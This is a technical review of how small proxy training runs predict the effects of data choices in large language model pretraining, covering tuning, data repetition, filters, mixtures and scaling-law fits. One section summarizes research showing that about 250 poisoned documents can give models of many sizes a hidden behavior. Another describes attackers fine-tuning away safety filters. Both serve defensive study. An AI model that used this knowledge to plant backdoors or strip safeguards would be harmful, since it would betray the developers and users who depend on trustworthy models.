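An alternative is to tune every proxy. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much work this takes. They trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters on the same data with randomly drawn hyperparameters and kept the best runs at each size. They then checked whether the results followed a scaling law, a formula for loss based on model size and the number of training tokens.

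With 4 settings per model size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too erratic to fit. With 64 settings, a law appeared but predicted larger models poorly. It became accurate only with 256. Other choices that researchers have argued over, such as which parameters to count, mattered much less.

Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. It needs to try 37 settings with the smaller model, or 10 with the larger one, to have a 95% chance.

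Even that is too coarse for comparing recipes. Meng and colleagues' random and classifier-picked samples differed by 0.047 bits per byte, which for English text is nearly the same as bits per character. If one proxy's loss is 0.1 above the best it could reach and its rival's is at its best, the difference due to tuning is about twice the difference between those two datasets.

Getting closer is also harder for small models. Near the best setting, loss rises with the square of the distance from it. If γ hyperparameters matter, the chance that a random setting lands within distance x is proportional to x^γ, so the nearest of M settings lies at a distance of about M^(−1/γ). The remaining error is then proportional to

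M^(−2/γ)

Trying four times as many settings halves the error when γ = 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth when γ = 1. Lourie and colleagues estimate that γ falls as models grow and eventually reaches 1. For a developer who uses one fixed setting, a bad choice is therefore a greater risk for the proxies than for the full run.

Small runs use so little compute that large searches are possible. By the square law, one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 settings at each of the four smallest sizes, 4 to 34 million parameters, takes about a third of the compute of a single 1-billion-parameter run. That is practical for one design, but tuning 25 recipes this way would take as much compute as about eight such runs.

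Lourie and colleagues used their approach to decide where a transformer should place its normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Placing them before each block gave better results over the sizes they trained and made the models easier to tune. They tried 128 to 512 settings per size, using as much compute as about five 1-billion-parameter runs.

Lourie and colleagues' remedy is to tune each small model until it is close to its best, so that its loss can be used to fit a scaling law, although small errors grow when the law is extrapolated far. Wang and colleagues instead keep the model far from its best, in a range where the settings hardly affect how recipes rank. The resulting losses can rank recipes but cannot forecast the full run's loss.

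Lourie and colleagues also restrict their method to changes in the model. As long as the training data stay the same, models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, so the model that reaches a given loss with less compute is better. When the data change, loss is a less reliable guide to ability, because a data recipe can lower the loss on some test text without making the model more capable. Careful tuning would still make the losses of two recipes comparable, but a developer could not tell from those losses alone whether the recipe with the lower loss produces the more capable model. The same doubt applies to rankings from a tiny learning rate if they are based only on loss.

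### Keeping the number of repeats the same

A shorter run also changes how often the model sees each document. If a run uses T tokens and takes a share h of them from a source with n distinct tokens, it passes over that source

hT / n

times. Suppose a full run uses 2 billion tokens and takes 30% of them from a source of 117 million. It passes over the source 5.1 times. A proxy with a sixteenth of the tokens takes 37.5 million from the source, or 0.3 passes. Without the repetition, the scarce source looks better than it will in the full run.

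The remedy is to shrink the source along with the run. If the proxy uses T/S tokens and keeps only a fraction 1/S of every source, the number of passes is

h(T/S) / (n/S) = hT / n

which is the same as before. In the example, the proxy would take its 37.5 million tokens from a sample of 7.3 million and again make 5.1 passes.

The developers of the MiniMax-01 language model used this correction, and Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) later tested it in *Repetition Mismatch*. They mixed FineWeb, a large web corpus, with a small source of good text, either 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles (WikiText) or 120 million tokens of medical abstracts from PubMed. For each of five model sizes, they searched for the best mixture in steps of 5 percentage points, first in short runs and then in full runs of about 3.8 billion tokens. The table gives the best share of WikiText for the 1.17-billion-parameter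 model.

| Tokens in the run | Whole source available | Passes over the source | Source shrunk with the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 4.8 | 15% |

When the whole source is available, the best share falls steeply as the run gets longer, while the best number of passes stays between 2 and 5. A developer who applied the best share from the shortest run directly to the full run would train only on WikiText, an error of 0.85 in the share. The correction reduces this error to 0.10. Results from the shortest run were similar with PubMed, where the correction reduced the error from 0.70 to 0.15, and at 757 million parameters, where it reduced the error from 0.75 to 0.05 for WikiText and from 0.65 to 0.10 for PubMed.

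An error of 0.10 is still large when the best share is 15%, because the proxy then recommends only 5%. For all five model sizes and both sources, every corrected prediction from a single short run put the share of good text too low, probably because the shrunken source has too little variety. A model with 1.17 billion parameters can quickly memorize 7.3 million tokens, so repetition starts to hurt earlier than in the full run.

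Because of this effect, the correction increased the error for the smallest model. The best full run at 30 million parameters took 75% of its tokens from WikiText, making about 24 passes over it. The corrected proxy, trained on a sixteenth of WikiText, gave a recommended share of only 20%, an error of 0.55. Without the correction, the error was 0.25.

Several short runs of increasing length can replace the correction, because their trend can be extrapolated to the full run. Doubling the run length once lowered the best share from 100% to 70%, and four doublings at that rate would lower it to 0.7⁴, or 24%. This prediction is off by 0.09, about the same as the prediction from the single corrected run. It uses 19% of the full run's tokens for each mixture tried, compared with 6% for the corrected run, so at this size the correction reduces the tokens needed by roughly a factor of three.

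With two or more short runs, the correction often did worse. Zhou and colleagues report 30 such comparisons and treat differences below 0.05, the step size of their search, as ties. The corrected method did worse in 11, better in 1 and tied in 18. At 1.17 billion parameters, the prediction from three corrected runs on WikiText missed by 0.22. The best share had risen from 5% in the second run to 15% in the third, and the fitted line extrapolated that rise to 37%. The third run alone gave exactly the right answer. When every run uses the same number of passes, there should be little trend left to extrapolate, and fitting one mainly amplifies errors.

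When the mixture included both small sources, one corrected run was no longer enough. The mixture it recommended raised the loss by 0.08 at 757 million parameters and by 0.09 at 124 million. Two runs were enough to find the best mixture for the larger model, but for the smaller one it took four to get within about 0.001 of the best loss.

The proxy had as many parameters as the target in all these experiments, so they test shorter runs and smaller samples but not smaller models. Zhou and colleagues measured loss only on text like the scarce source, never on web text or benchmarks. Most results come from single runs, but repeating ten of them with three seeds each changed the loss by at most 0.0085.

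Reflection AI had to test many small datasets for Beam's midtraining, a late phase of training on selected sources. Each proxy took half of its tokens from the source under test and half from the mixture of the previous large run. The large share makes the source's effect easier to see, but the proxy must be the right length to make the same number of passes over the source as the full run. For example, a source that will supply 1% of a trillion-token phase contributes 10 billion tokens, so its proxy should run for 20 billion tokens. The source is still 50 times as concentrated in the proxy, so its effect may differ from the one in the full mixture.

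### The best number of repeats at different model sizes

Proxies usually have fewer parameters than the target, and the number of passes over the data that suits a small model may not suit a large one. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained models of five sizes on the same pool of 100 million tokens. The pool supplied 80% of the training tokens and web text supplied the rest, so more passes also meant a longer run. They tested seven pass counts from 4 to 48, and the table shows which gave the lowest loss for each model size.

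| Parameters | PubMed | Caselaw (court decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 48 | 48 |
| 50 million | 32 | 32 |
| 80 million | 16 | 24 |
| 200 million | 12 | 12 |
| 520 million | 8 | 12 |

If a developer copied the best number from the 80-million-parameter model to the 520-million-parameter model, the larger model's loss would be well above its best, by 0.85 nats for PubMed and 2.49 nats for Caselaw (a nat is 1.44 bits).

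On a third dataset, Proof-Pile-2, which contains formal mathematics and code, 16 passes narrowly beat 8 at 50 million parameters. At 520 million, 8 passes, with half the training tokens, beat 16 by 0.52 nats over six seeds and by 0.51 over six new ones. In a separate test with 50-million-parameter models and a fixed run length, 32 passes at an 80% share again did worse than 16 passes at a 40% share, so the longer runs are not the whole explanation.

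Wang and Kanamori use the small models to pick a shortlist rather than a single answer. At 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, they calculate the gap between the loss for each number of passes and the lowest loss at that model size. They fit a straight line to these gaps against the logarithm of model size, extend it to the target size and keep the three numbers of passes with the smallest predicted gaps. Before training the largest models, they chose 4, 8 and 12 passes for PubMed and 8, 12 and 16 for Caselaw. Each list included the best of the seven numbers of passes for its dataset.

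By the 6ND formula, the small runs and the shortlisted large ones together used 66% less compute than testing all seven numbers at 520 million parameters. But a fixed list of 8, 12 and 32, which needs no small runs, contained the same winners and, by recorded running times, would have taken 325 GPU hours instead of 361. The shortlist beat the fixed list only at 80 million parameters, by 0.04 to 0.06 nats, so there is only weak evidence that small runs help to choose the list.

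In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend when they repeated code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text one to seven times within a larger body of web text. The best number of passes rose slightly with model size (correlation 0.40), but the type of text mattered more. Mathematics did best with about five passes and the other three with fewer, and the best number was higher for text that the models predicted well.

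The two studies differ in whether the amount of distinct text grew with the model. Li and colleagues kept the number of tokens per parameter constant, at more than 100, and made the repeated source a fixed fraction of the total, so a model twice as large had twice as much distinct text. Wang and Kanamori used a pool of 100 million tokens for every model, which gave the smallest model 2.9 distinct tokens per parameter and the largest 0.2. The largest model could therefore memorize the pool much sooner. When Li and colleagues instead kept the amount of training data fixed, the best number of passes fell with model size in their experiments too.

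The number of distinct tokens per parameter could also explain the errors Zhou and colleagues found, and it may predict the direction of each kind of proxy's error.

| What the proxy shrinks | Distinct tokens per parameter, relative to the larger run | Best number of passes in the proxy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | More | Too high | Wang and Kanamori |
| Run length and source | Fewer | Too low | Zhou and colleagues |
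| Model, run length and source | The same | Slightly too low | Li and colleagues |

This is an interpretation of three separate studies, and no single experiment has tested it. Wang and Kanamori also used the same learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴, for every model size, so some of the steep fall in their results may be due to tuning rather than memorization.

If the pattern holds, the safest design is to shrink the model, the training run and the data source by the same factor. Li and colleagues recommend this proxy because a number of passes over the data that does not cause overfitting in the small model is unlikely to cause it in the large one.

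## Data changes whose effects grow, fade or reverse with scale

Matching the learning rate and the number of repeats removes only the scale bias that comes from the proxy's setup. Even with a well-designed proxy, some data changes affect large models differently from small ones. To find them, researchers have to measure the same change at several scales. In such sweeps, some effects reversed as models got larger, some grew, some could not be detected in small models, and some hardly changed.

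### How strict a quality filter should be

Designing a quality filter means deciding how to rank the documents and how far down the ranking to cut. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, tested both decisions with BETR, a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. They ranked a sample of 10 million web documents by similarity to each of about 14,000 questions that they did not use for testing, then scored each document by its best rank for any question. They trained a small classifier to predict these scores and ran it on the whole corpus.

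To find the best cutoff, they kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the tokens in Nemotron-CC, a web corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens. They trained models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters on each version and fitted curves for benchmark accuracy against compute. The strictest filter left 189 billion tokens and the longest run used 152 billion, so no run had to repeat data.

Below about 10²¹ operations, keeping 3% gave the highest accuracy. Around 10²², 10% was best, and beyond 10²³ the fitted curves put 30% ahead. Mizrahi and colleagues summarize the trend as

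best share to keep, in percent ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

which raises the share by 78% for every tenfold increase in compute. A team with proxy runs of 10²⁰ operations, enough to train 1.2 billion parameters on 14 billion tokens, would choose the 3% filter. For a full run with 100 times the compute, the best of the four settings is 10%.

The direction of this trend is much more certain than its speed. The largest models in the sweep used 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the advantage of keeping 30% of the tokens is a forecast. On a second corpus, DCLM-RefinedWeb, the exponent was 0.14 instead of 0.25. For a run with as much compute as Beam's, the two formulas imply keeping 54% and 16% of the tokens. The shift was also slower when the researchers fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only lengthened the training, which is closer to how Reflection AI trained Beam. In that case, they forecast that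 the best share to keep would not change from 10% to 30% below 10²⁴ operations.

Some larger runs show directly, without curve fitting, that filtering helps less when training is longer. Mizrahi and colleagues trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens and again on 1.4 trillion. With DCLM-RefinedWeb, keeping the top 10% rather than all the data raised average accuracy by 6.3 points in the shorter run and 3.2 in the longer one. With Nemotron-CC, the gain fell from 5.1 points to 2.6. Ten repeated runs had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, so differences between seeds can't explain the drop. Part of the drop may occur because scores have less room to rise as models improve.

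The researchers suggest that small models need closely selected text, while larger ones can also learn from noisier text and benefit from its variety.

The ranking of documents carried over to larger scales much better than the cutoff did. With 10% of the tokens kept, BETR beat an established quality classifier at every level of compute from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations, and in the runs of 1.4 trillion tokens. A team using a small proxy could have picked the right ranking but would have picked the wrong fraction of the data to keep.

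### Filtering a fixed pool of text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the case where text is scarce and compute is plentiful. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five common filters. The loosest, which drops documents with hardly any common English words, left 50% of the tokens. RefinedWeb, a set of cleaning rules, left 13%. DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier, left 2%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data for as long as it helped, and measured average loss on three cleaner text collections.

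At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text still performed worse after 100 billion tokens than models trained on four of the five filtered versions. At 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text gave better results than all five once training was long enough, and this happened earlier in larger models. A team that tested the filters only on the smallest model would therefore have kept one that made larger models worse when they were trained for long enough.

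One reason is that filtering a fixed pool leaves the model less data to learn from. The RefinedWeb filter keeps 13% of the pool, or 87 million tokens, which a model with a billion parameters soon exhausts. After one pass over the unfiltered pool, such a model had a lower loss than it could reach with any amount of training on the filtered version. With a pool of 2 billion tokens, reaching this point took about three passes over the unfiltered data, and with 10 billion it took about ten. The last pool was 15 times the size of the first, and it took about 150 times as much training before the filter stopped being worthwhile.

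Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered Common Crawl would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times the compute they cite for a frontier model of 2025. In one version of the estimate they assume 600 tokens per parameter, which implies training a model with 17 trillion parameters for about 42 passes over the pool. The largest pool they tested was 24,000 times smaller, so the figure is a rough guide at best. For now, it gives developers with plenty of text no reason to stop filtering.

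The extra text must also do the model some good, or at least little harm, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the result. To test this, the researchers added documents with their words in random order. Any amount of this text made the smallest model worse. In the model with 330 million parameters, all but the largest amount lowered the loss once training passed about 11 billion tokens. Shuffled documents still show which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Documents of random letter strings contain no such information, but they also did less harm as the models grew.

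The proposed mechanism is *capacity*, the amount a model can store. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of it for a simple linear network that can store a limited number of patterns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning a pattern in the useful text reduces the squared error by 1 and learning a pattern in the junk reduces it by 3. A network that can store only one pattern stores the junk, since that lowers its training error most. If the junk is filtered out, it stores the useful pattern instead. A network that can store both learns the useful pattern with or without the filter. This explains why junk becomes harmless, but not why it becomes helpful.

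The argument holds only if the model can tell the two kinds of text apart. It can't do this at the first word of a document, where the shuffled documents gave no advantage, and Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to change this. More capacity wouldn't help with false statements in ordinary-looking text either. They judge such text to be rare in Common Crawl because, in a check of four exam subjects, documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least 12 to 1.

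Both sweeps favor lighter filters at larger scale, but for partly different reasons. In the BETR sweep, the strict filter left enough text for every run, so it only reduced the variety of the training data. In the fixed pool, it also left too few tokens, so the model had to repeat text. The sweeps also started from different data. DCLM-RefinedWeb, one of the two corpora that Mizrahi and colleagues filtered, had already been through the RefinedWeb cleaning, so keeping 100% of it is roughly equivalent to using what Mohri and colleagues count as a heavily filtered version. A looser cutoff at 10²³ operations is therefore consistent with a need for basic cleaning up to 10³⁰.

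### Removing unwanted knowledge

A safety filter is meant to stop a model from learning something. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how well this works in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small learn too little about weapons for a direct test, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge of biology.

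They compared two kinds of filter. A document filter discards every document that a classifier labels as medical. A token filter keeps the document but acts on the medical words in it. In the stronger form of token filtering, they replaced those words with a blank marker and didn't train the model to predict them.

The researchers estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model used about 30 times that much compute, and the token-filtered model more than 7,000 times. Both ratios rose steadily with model size.

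By the square law, a factor of 30 means that the filtered model is about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered one with 330 million parameters. A factor of 7,000 corresponds to about 21 million parameters, which is below the smallest listed size, so that factor probably depends on extrapolating the unfiltered curve beyond the measured models.

A difference in slope is enough to produce this growth. Suppose that the medical loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) without the filter and C^(−b) with it, where b is smaller than a. An unfiltered run then needs compute proportional to C^(b/a) to match a filtered run of compute C, so the slowdown grows as

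C^(1 − b/a)

If b were half of a, increasing compute 100-fold would multiply the slowdown by 10. Rathi and Radford did find shallower slopes for the filtered models.

Larger models learn more from whatever text they get, which can explain why safety filters become more effective with scale while quality filters become less useful. A quality filter discards some text that a large model can use but a small model hardly can, so the loss from discarding it grows with scale. A safety filter is meant to cause such a loss. The unfiltered model keeps getting better at medicine as it grows, but the filtered model has little medical text to learn from, so the gap between them widens.

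A small proxy can therefore underestimate a safety filter's effect, or miss it if the measure is wrong. When Rathi and Radford gave their smaller models medical exam questions, even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether the filter had any effect. Only the 1.8-billion-parameter models gave a usable result. At that size, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and lost little elsewhere, though the token filter slightly reduced performance in biology.

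The researchers also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text, as an attacker with access to the parameters might, and measured how much training they needed to match the unfiltered model. As a share of the original training compute, this amount fell as the models grew, so by this measure the filter weakened with scale. The share fell faster for a standard method of erasing knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo the token filter as to undo the erasure.

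Rathi and Radford warn that the main trend could also reverse at larger scale. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the classifier misses, or from material in a user's prompt.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of a safety filter on a larger model, used a model with 6.9 billion parameters. According to Rathi and Radford, the filtered model was about ten times more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than models with the best safeguards added after training. This is valuable evidence that filtering can work at a realistic size, but a result at one size doesn't show how the advantage changes with scale. It could grow to a hundredfold in a much larger model, or disappear. A developer can't add this result to the curve from the medical experiments, because the filter, the subject and the measure all differ. To find the trend,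 researchers would have to train models of several sizes with the same filter and run the same attack on each.

### Facts that small models never learn

A small proxy model can also show no effect from a data source that a larger model would learn well. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with biographies of 320,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Because the people were invented, the researchers could count exactly how many facts a model had memorized.

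The experiments used models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained on 32 billion tokens. When biographies made up a fixed share of the training text, small models recalled almost nothing from them, but above a certain model size recall jumped to more than 60%. Raising the share at a fixed model size produced the same pattern. Recall in a 70-million-parameter model stayed near zero while biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%.

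Training for longer barely helped. With biographies making up 20% of the training data, the researchers extended the 70-million-parameter model's run to 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but recall was still near zero. Using a finer measure than accuracy doesn't solve the problem either, since the loss on the biographies showed the same kind of jump.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a choice about where to spend limited capacity. Let M be the number of bits a model can store and r the share of biographies in its training text. Let p be the chance that a particular fact comes up in a random draw from the biographies. Storing one more bit about these facts lowers the overall loss by rp. The alternative is to spend the bit on web text. If the loss on web text is B + A/M^α, an extra bit there lowers the overall loss by (1 − r)αA/M^(α+1). Training that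 minimizes the total loss will store the facts only if

rp > (1 − r) αA / M^(α+1)

In a small model, each bit of capacity is more useful for modelling web text than for storing the facts, so all of it goes to web text. As capacity grows, the benefit of using another bit on web text falls. Because the facts are all equally common, they become worth learning at the same point, and the next bits go to them until the model has stored them all. The theory assumes that the model uses its capacity perfectly, which real training only approximates.

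The formula implies that the rarest fact a model can learn has a frequency proportional to 1/M^(α+1). The researchers tested this by varying how often different biographies appeared. They measured an exponent of 1.15, while the theory predicted 1.28. With an exponent of 1.15, a fact must appear about 14 times as often for a model with a tenth of the parameters to learn it. If a source makes up 1% of the data in the full run and the large model only just learns it, a proxy ten times smaller would need a share of about 14%. At 1%, the proxy would show no benefit from the source, and the developer might drop it.

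The same threshold could mislead a developer who tests a safety filter. If the proxy never learned the rare material, removing that material would appear to change nothing.

Shrinking the source along with the model should help a great deal. In the theory, the smallest share that a model can learn from is proportional to

S / M^(α+1)

where S is the number of facts in the source. With fewer facts, each one comes up more often. If S and M both shrink to a tenth, the required share rises by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.9, depending on whether one uses the measured exponent or the predicted one. This adds a reason to shrink the model, the run and the source together, which already seemed the safest way to handle repeated data.

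Gu and colleagues tested the effect of a smaller source, though not as a design for proxies. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies at shares of the training data that left its general ability intact. When they removed half of the biographies and kept the share the same, recall rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, recall was still near zero.

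Real sources will rarely produce such a sharp jump. Wikipedia contains some facts that are common on the web and others that are not, and each has its own threshold, so the total a model learns may rise smoothly with size. The thresholds can still matter for individual facts. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the researchers found that larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and that the minimum popularity needed fell roughly as a power of model size.

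### Proportions that shift with size

The capacity argument also applies when a model learns something from every source. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, used it to derive how the best data mixture depends on model size. In the simplest case, where each source teaches one separate kind of content, their formula for the loss is

loss = C + Σ Kᵢ / (rᵢ^αᵢ M^βᵢ)

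where rᵢ is the share of source i, M is the model's size, and C, the K's, the α's and the β's are constants. If all the β's were equal, a larger model would shrink every term by the same factor and the best mixture would be the same at every size. When they differ, the term with the smallest β shrinks most slowly. It comes to dominate the remaining loss, and the best mixture moves toward the source that reduces it.

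The best data mixture can shift gradually with model size. Suppose an even split between two sources is best at some small size. If α is 0.3 for both sources and their β's differ by 0.1, the best split for a model 100 times larger is 59% to 41%. The small-model result is close enough to be useful here, unlike a measured effect of zero for a source below its threshold.

To check whether models divide their capacity in fixed proportions, the researchers trained three sizes of model on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Going from the small model to the large one lowered the loss on knowledge 4.3 times as much as going from the small to the medium, but for mathematics the ratio was only 2.4. If capacity for both subjects grew in step with the model, and both were similarly hard to learn, the two ratios should have been about equal. In the best mixtures according to the fitted formula,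 the share of knowledge data rises with model size and the shares of mathematics and code fall.

They tested the result by midtraining a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. On a weighted average of seven benchmarks, the mixture from their formula scored 53.2%. A mixture optimized on small models with an older method, which doesn't adjust for size, scored 51.4%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the size adjustment may account for only part of the 1.8-point gap. The unadjusted mixture still beat a human-designed one, which scored 49.6%. This suggests that small models can help find a good mixture even when the best proportions change with size.

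### The number of documents and their share

For some interventions, a small proxy run misleads because developers usually keep proportions constant, while the effect depends on the number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied poisoned documents, which attackers plant in training data to give a model a hidden behavior. They found that about 250 of them affected models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so their poisoned share was far lower.

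If a developer randomly samples a twentieth of a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents, the sample will include only about 12 or 13 of them. A proxy model trained on that sample may then show no effect from the poisoning, even though the full model would. To see the effect, the developer has to keep all 250 documents in the smaller dataset and let their share rise.

That is the opposite of the advice for repeated sources and rare facts, which is to shrink the source with the run. A developer who doesn't know which rule applies to a small source can run the proxy with and without shrinking it. If the results differ, neither is a safe forecast until a larger run shows which pattern the effect follows.

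### A gain that lasts when its explanation fails

Some effects carry over to larger models. *Pre-pretraining* is a short warm-up on artificial sequences before a model sees real text. These sequences are often made of matched opening and closing brackets, with several kinds of bracket interleaved. Earlier experiments with models of up to a billion parameters found that this warm-up made later training more efficient. Researchers' explanation was that a model learns something about grammar from nested brackets.

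Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, repeated the test at larger sizes. They trained models on brackets for 500 steps, then on one of four mixtures of real text for 10,000 steps (about 21 billion tokens). Compared with models that skipped the bracket training, average scores on ten benchmarks were higher by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. When the extra 500 steps used ordinary text instead, the differences were −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points. The benefit therefore seems to come from the brackets rather than the longer training.

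The results behind these averages varied between mixtures. On the mixture with the most scientific text, the model with 1 billion parameters did 0.5 points worse after the warm-up, and the one with 3 billion did no better. Most settings had only one run, so the small differences between sizes may well be noise. At 3 billion parameters, the gain remained after 100 billion tokens, and the warm-up saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary training.

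The overall gain from the bracket task was easy to reproduce, but the explanation for it held up less well. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that scores on a grammar test did not consistently move with benchmark scores across model sizes. Benchmark scores improved only with warm-up tasks that also made the models better at retrieving words from much earlier in a text. A developer who had used grammar scores in small models to choose between warm-up tasks could therefore have picked the wrong one. The gain also does not carry over to every kind of data. It persisted when the researchers increased the amount of mathematics 13-fold, but collapsed when they removed web text from the mixture.

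### Warning signs in small runs

The table pairs each data change with a sign that a developer could look for before the full run. The signs follow from the mechanisms, but nobody has yet tested how reliably they predict that an effect will change with scale.

| Data change | What happened at larger scale | Likely mechanism | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict quality filter, ample text | A lighter filter became best | Larger models learn more from noisy, varied text | The best cutoff loosens between two proxy sizes |
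| Any common filter, fixed pool | Unfiltered text overtook the filtered versions | More capacity, and filtered text runs out | The full run would repeat the filtered text many times |
| Filter against unwanted knowledge | The effect grew | The unfiltered model keeps learning the subject | The unfiltered proxy scores at chance on the subject |
| Rare source of facts | Recall jumped from near zero | Small models spend their capacity on common text | The proxy recalls nothing until the share is much higher |
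| Proportions of several sources | Best share of knowledge data rose; mathematics and code fell | Losses on different sources fall at different rates | Loss on one source improves faster than on others as proxies grow |
| Poisoned documents | A near-constant number had a similar effect | The effect depends on the number, not the share | Keeping the number and keeping the share give different results |
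| Warm-up on bracket sequences | The benchmark gain lasted | Better retrieval from earlier text, not grammar | The measure behind the explanation stops moving with the benchmarks |

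## Forecasts from scaling curves fitted to several small runs

When an effect changes from one proxy size to the next, a developer can measure the loss at several sizes, fit a scaling law and extend it to the full run. The usual formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues made popular, has three terms:

loss = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, the *floor*, is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The developer trains models of several sizes for several lengths of time, fits the formula's five constants to the measured losses, and then puts the full run's N and D into the formula to get the forecast.

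For a fixed amount of compute, which fixes the product ND, the formula also gives the best way to divide it. The loss is lowest when

p · a/N^p = q · b/D^q

and the part of the loss above the floor then falls in proportion to C^(−pq/(p+q)). If p and q are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and ten times the compute removes 29% of the excess.

The method works well for short extrapolations. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to carefully tuned models with 4 to 34 million parameters and forecast the loss at 268 million, which takes 64 times the compute of the largest models in the fit. The typical error was about 0.0045 bits per character. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of each run, as developers do in full runs, cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%.

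The small runs should also vary in how many tokens they use per parameter. Many developers keep this ratio fixed, which is convenient but leaves the formula underdetermined, as Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. The exponents p and q are often nearly equal. If they are exactly equal and D = kN in every run, the formula becomes

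loss = E + (a + b/k^p) / N^p

and the runs reveal only the sum in the brackets. Suppose the exponent is 0.3, the proxies use 20 tokens per parameter, and the sum is 6 with N in millions. The sum could consist of 4 for model size and 2 for data, or the other way around. Both versions fit the small runs equally well. For a full run with 10 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens per parameter, the first gives a loss of 0.29 above the floor and the second 0.20. The ambiguity does no harm if the full run keeps the proxies' ratio.

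### A small misfit and a large error in the floor

At scales far beyond the small runs, the floor makes up most of the loss, and small runs give little information about the floor because their losses are still far above it. Recipe A from the earlier invented example has a true loss of 2.00 + 0.80 C^(−0.1). A team trains four proxies, at C = 1, 4, 16 and 64, and its fitting program returns 1.80 + 1.00 C^(−0.0764).

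| Compute C | True loss of A | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.800 | 2.800 |
| 4 | 2.696 | 2.700 |
| 16 | 2.606 | 2.609 |
| 64 | 2.528 | 2.528 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.201 | 2.148 |

Over the four proxies, the curves never differ by more than 0.004, so slight tuning errors would be enough to produce the wrong curve. The wrong curve's floor is 0.20 too low, and its forecast for recipe A at C = 1,000,000 is 0.053 too low. Recipe B's true loss at that scale is 2.151. Even with a perfect forecast for B, the team would choose A and end up with a loss 0.050 higher than necessary. At larger scales, the forecast error would approach 0.20.

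Leaving the floor out of the formula produces a larger forecast error. A curve of the form a/C^p through the first and last proxies stays within 0.01 of the true losses between them, but at C = 1,000,000 its forecast is 0.21 too low.

Lourie and colleagues saw the same thing in real models. They drew separate samples of their tuning runs, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, and fitted a law to each sample. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged at larger scales, because the estimated loss floor varied widely between samples. All the fits used the same kind of model and the same data, so the spread at large scale was sampling noise. They conclude that a developer shouldn't pick the design with the lowest extrapolated loss, and should give most weight to comparisons near the sizes trained.

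Their comparison of two transformer designs depended on whether the fitted curves shared a floor. The design with normalization before each block stayed ahead when they fitted a common floor, but when they gave each design its own, the curves predicted that the design with normalization after each block would overtake it at sizes larger than those they tested.

A common floor makes sense when only the network changes, since both designs learn from the same text and might well reach the same loss if they were large enough. It is harder to defend for two data recipes. If only one recipe includes medical text, the other may never reach as low a loss on medical text, even with a larger model and a longer run. The developer therefore usually has to estimate a separate floor for each recipe, and the errors in those estimates don't cancel when the recipes are compared.

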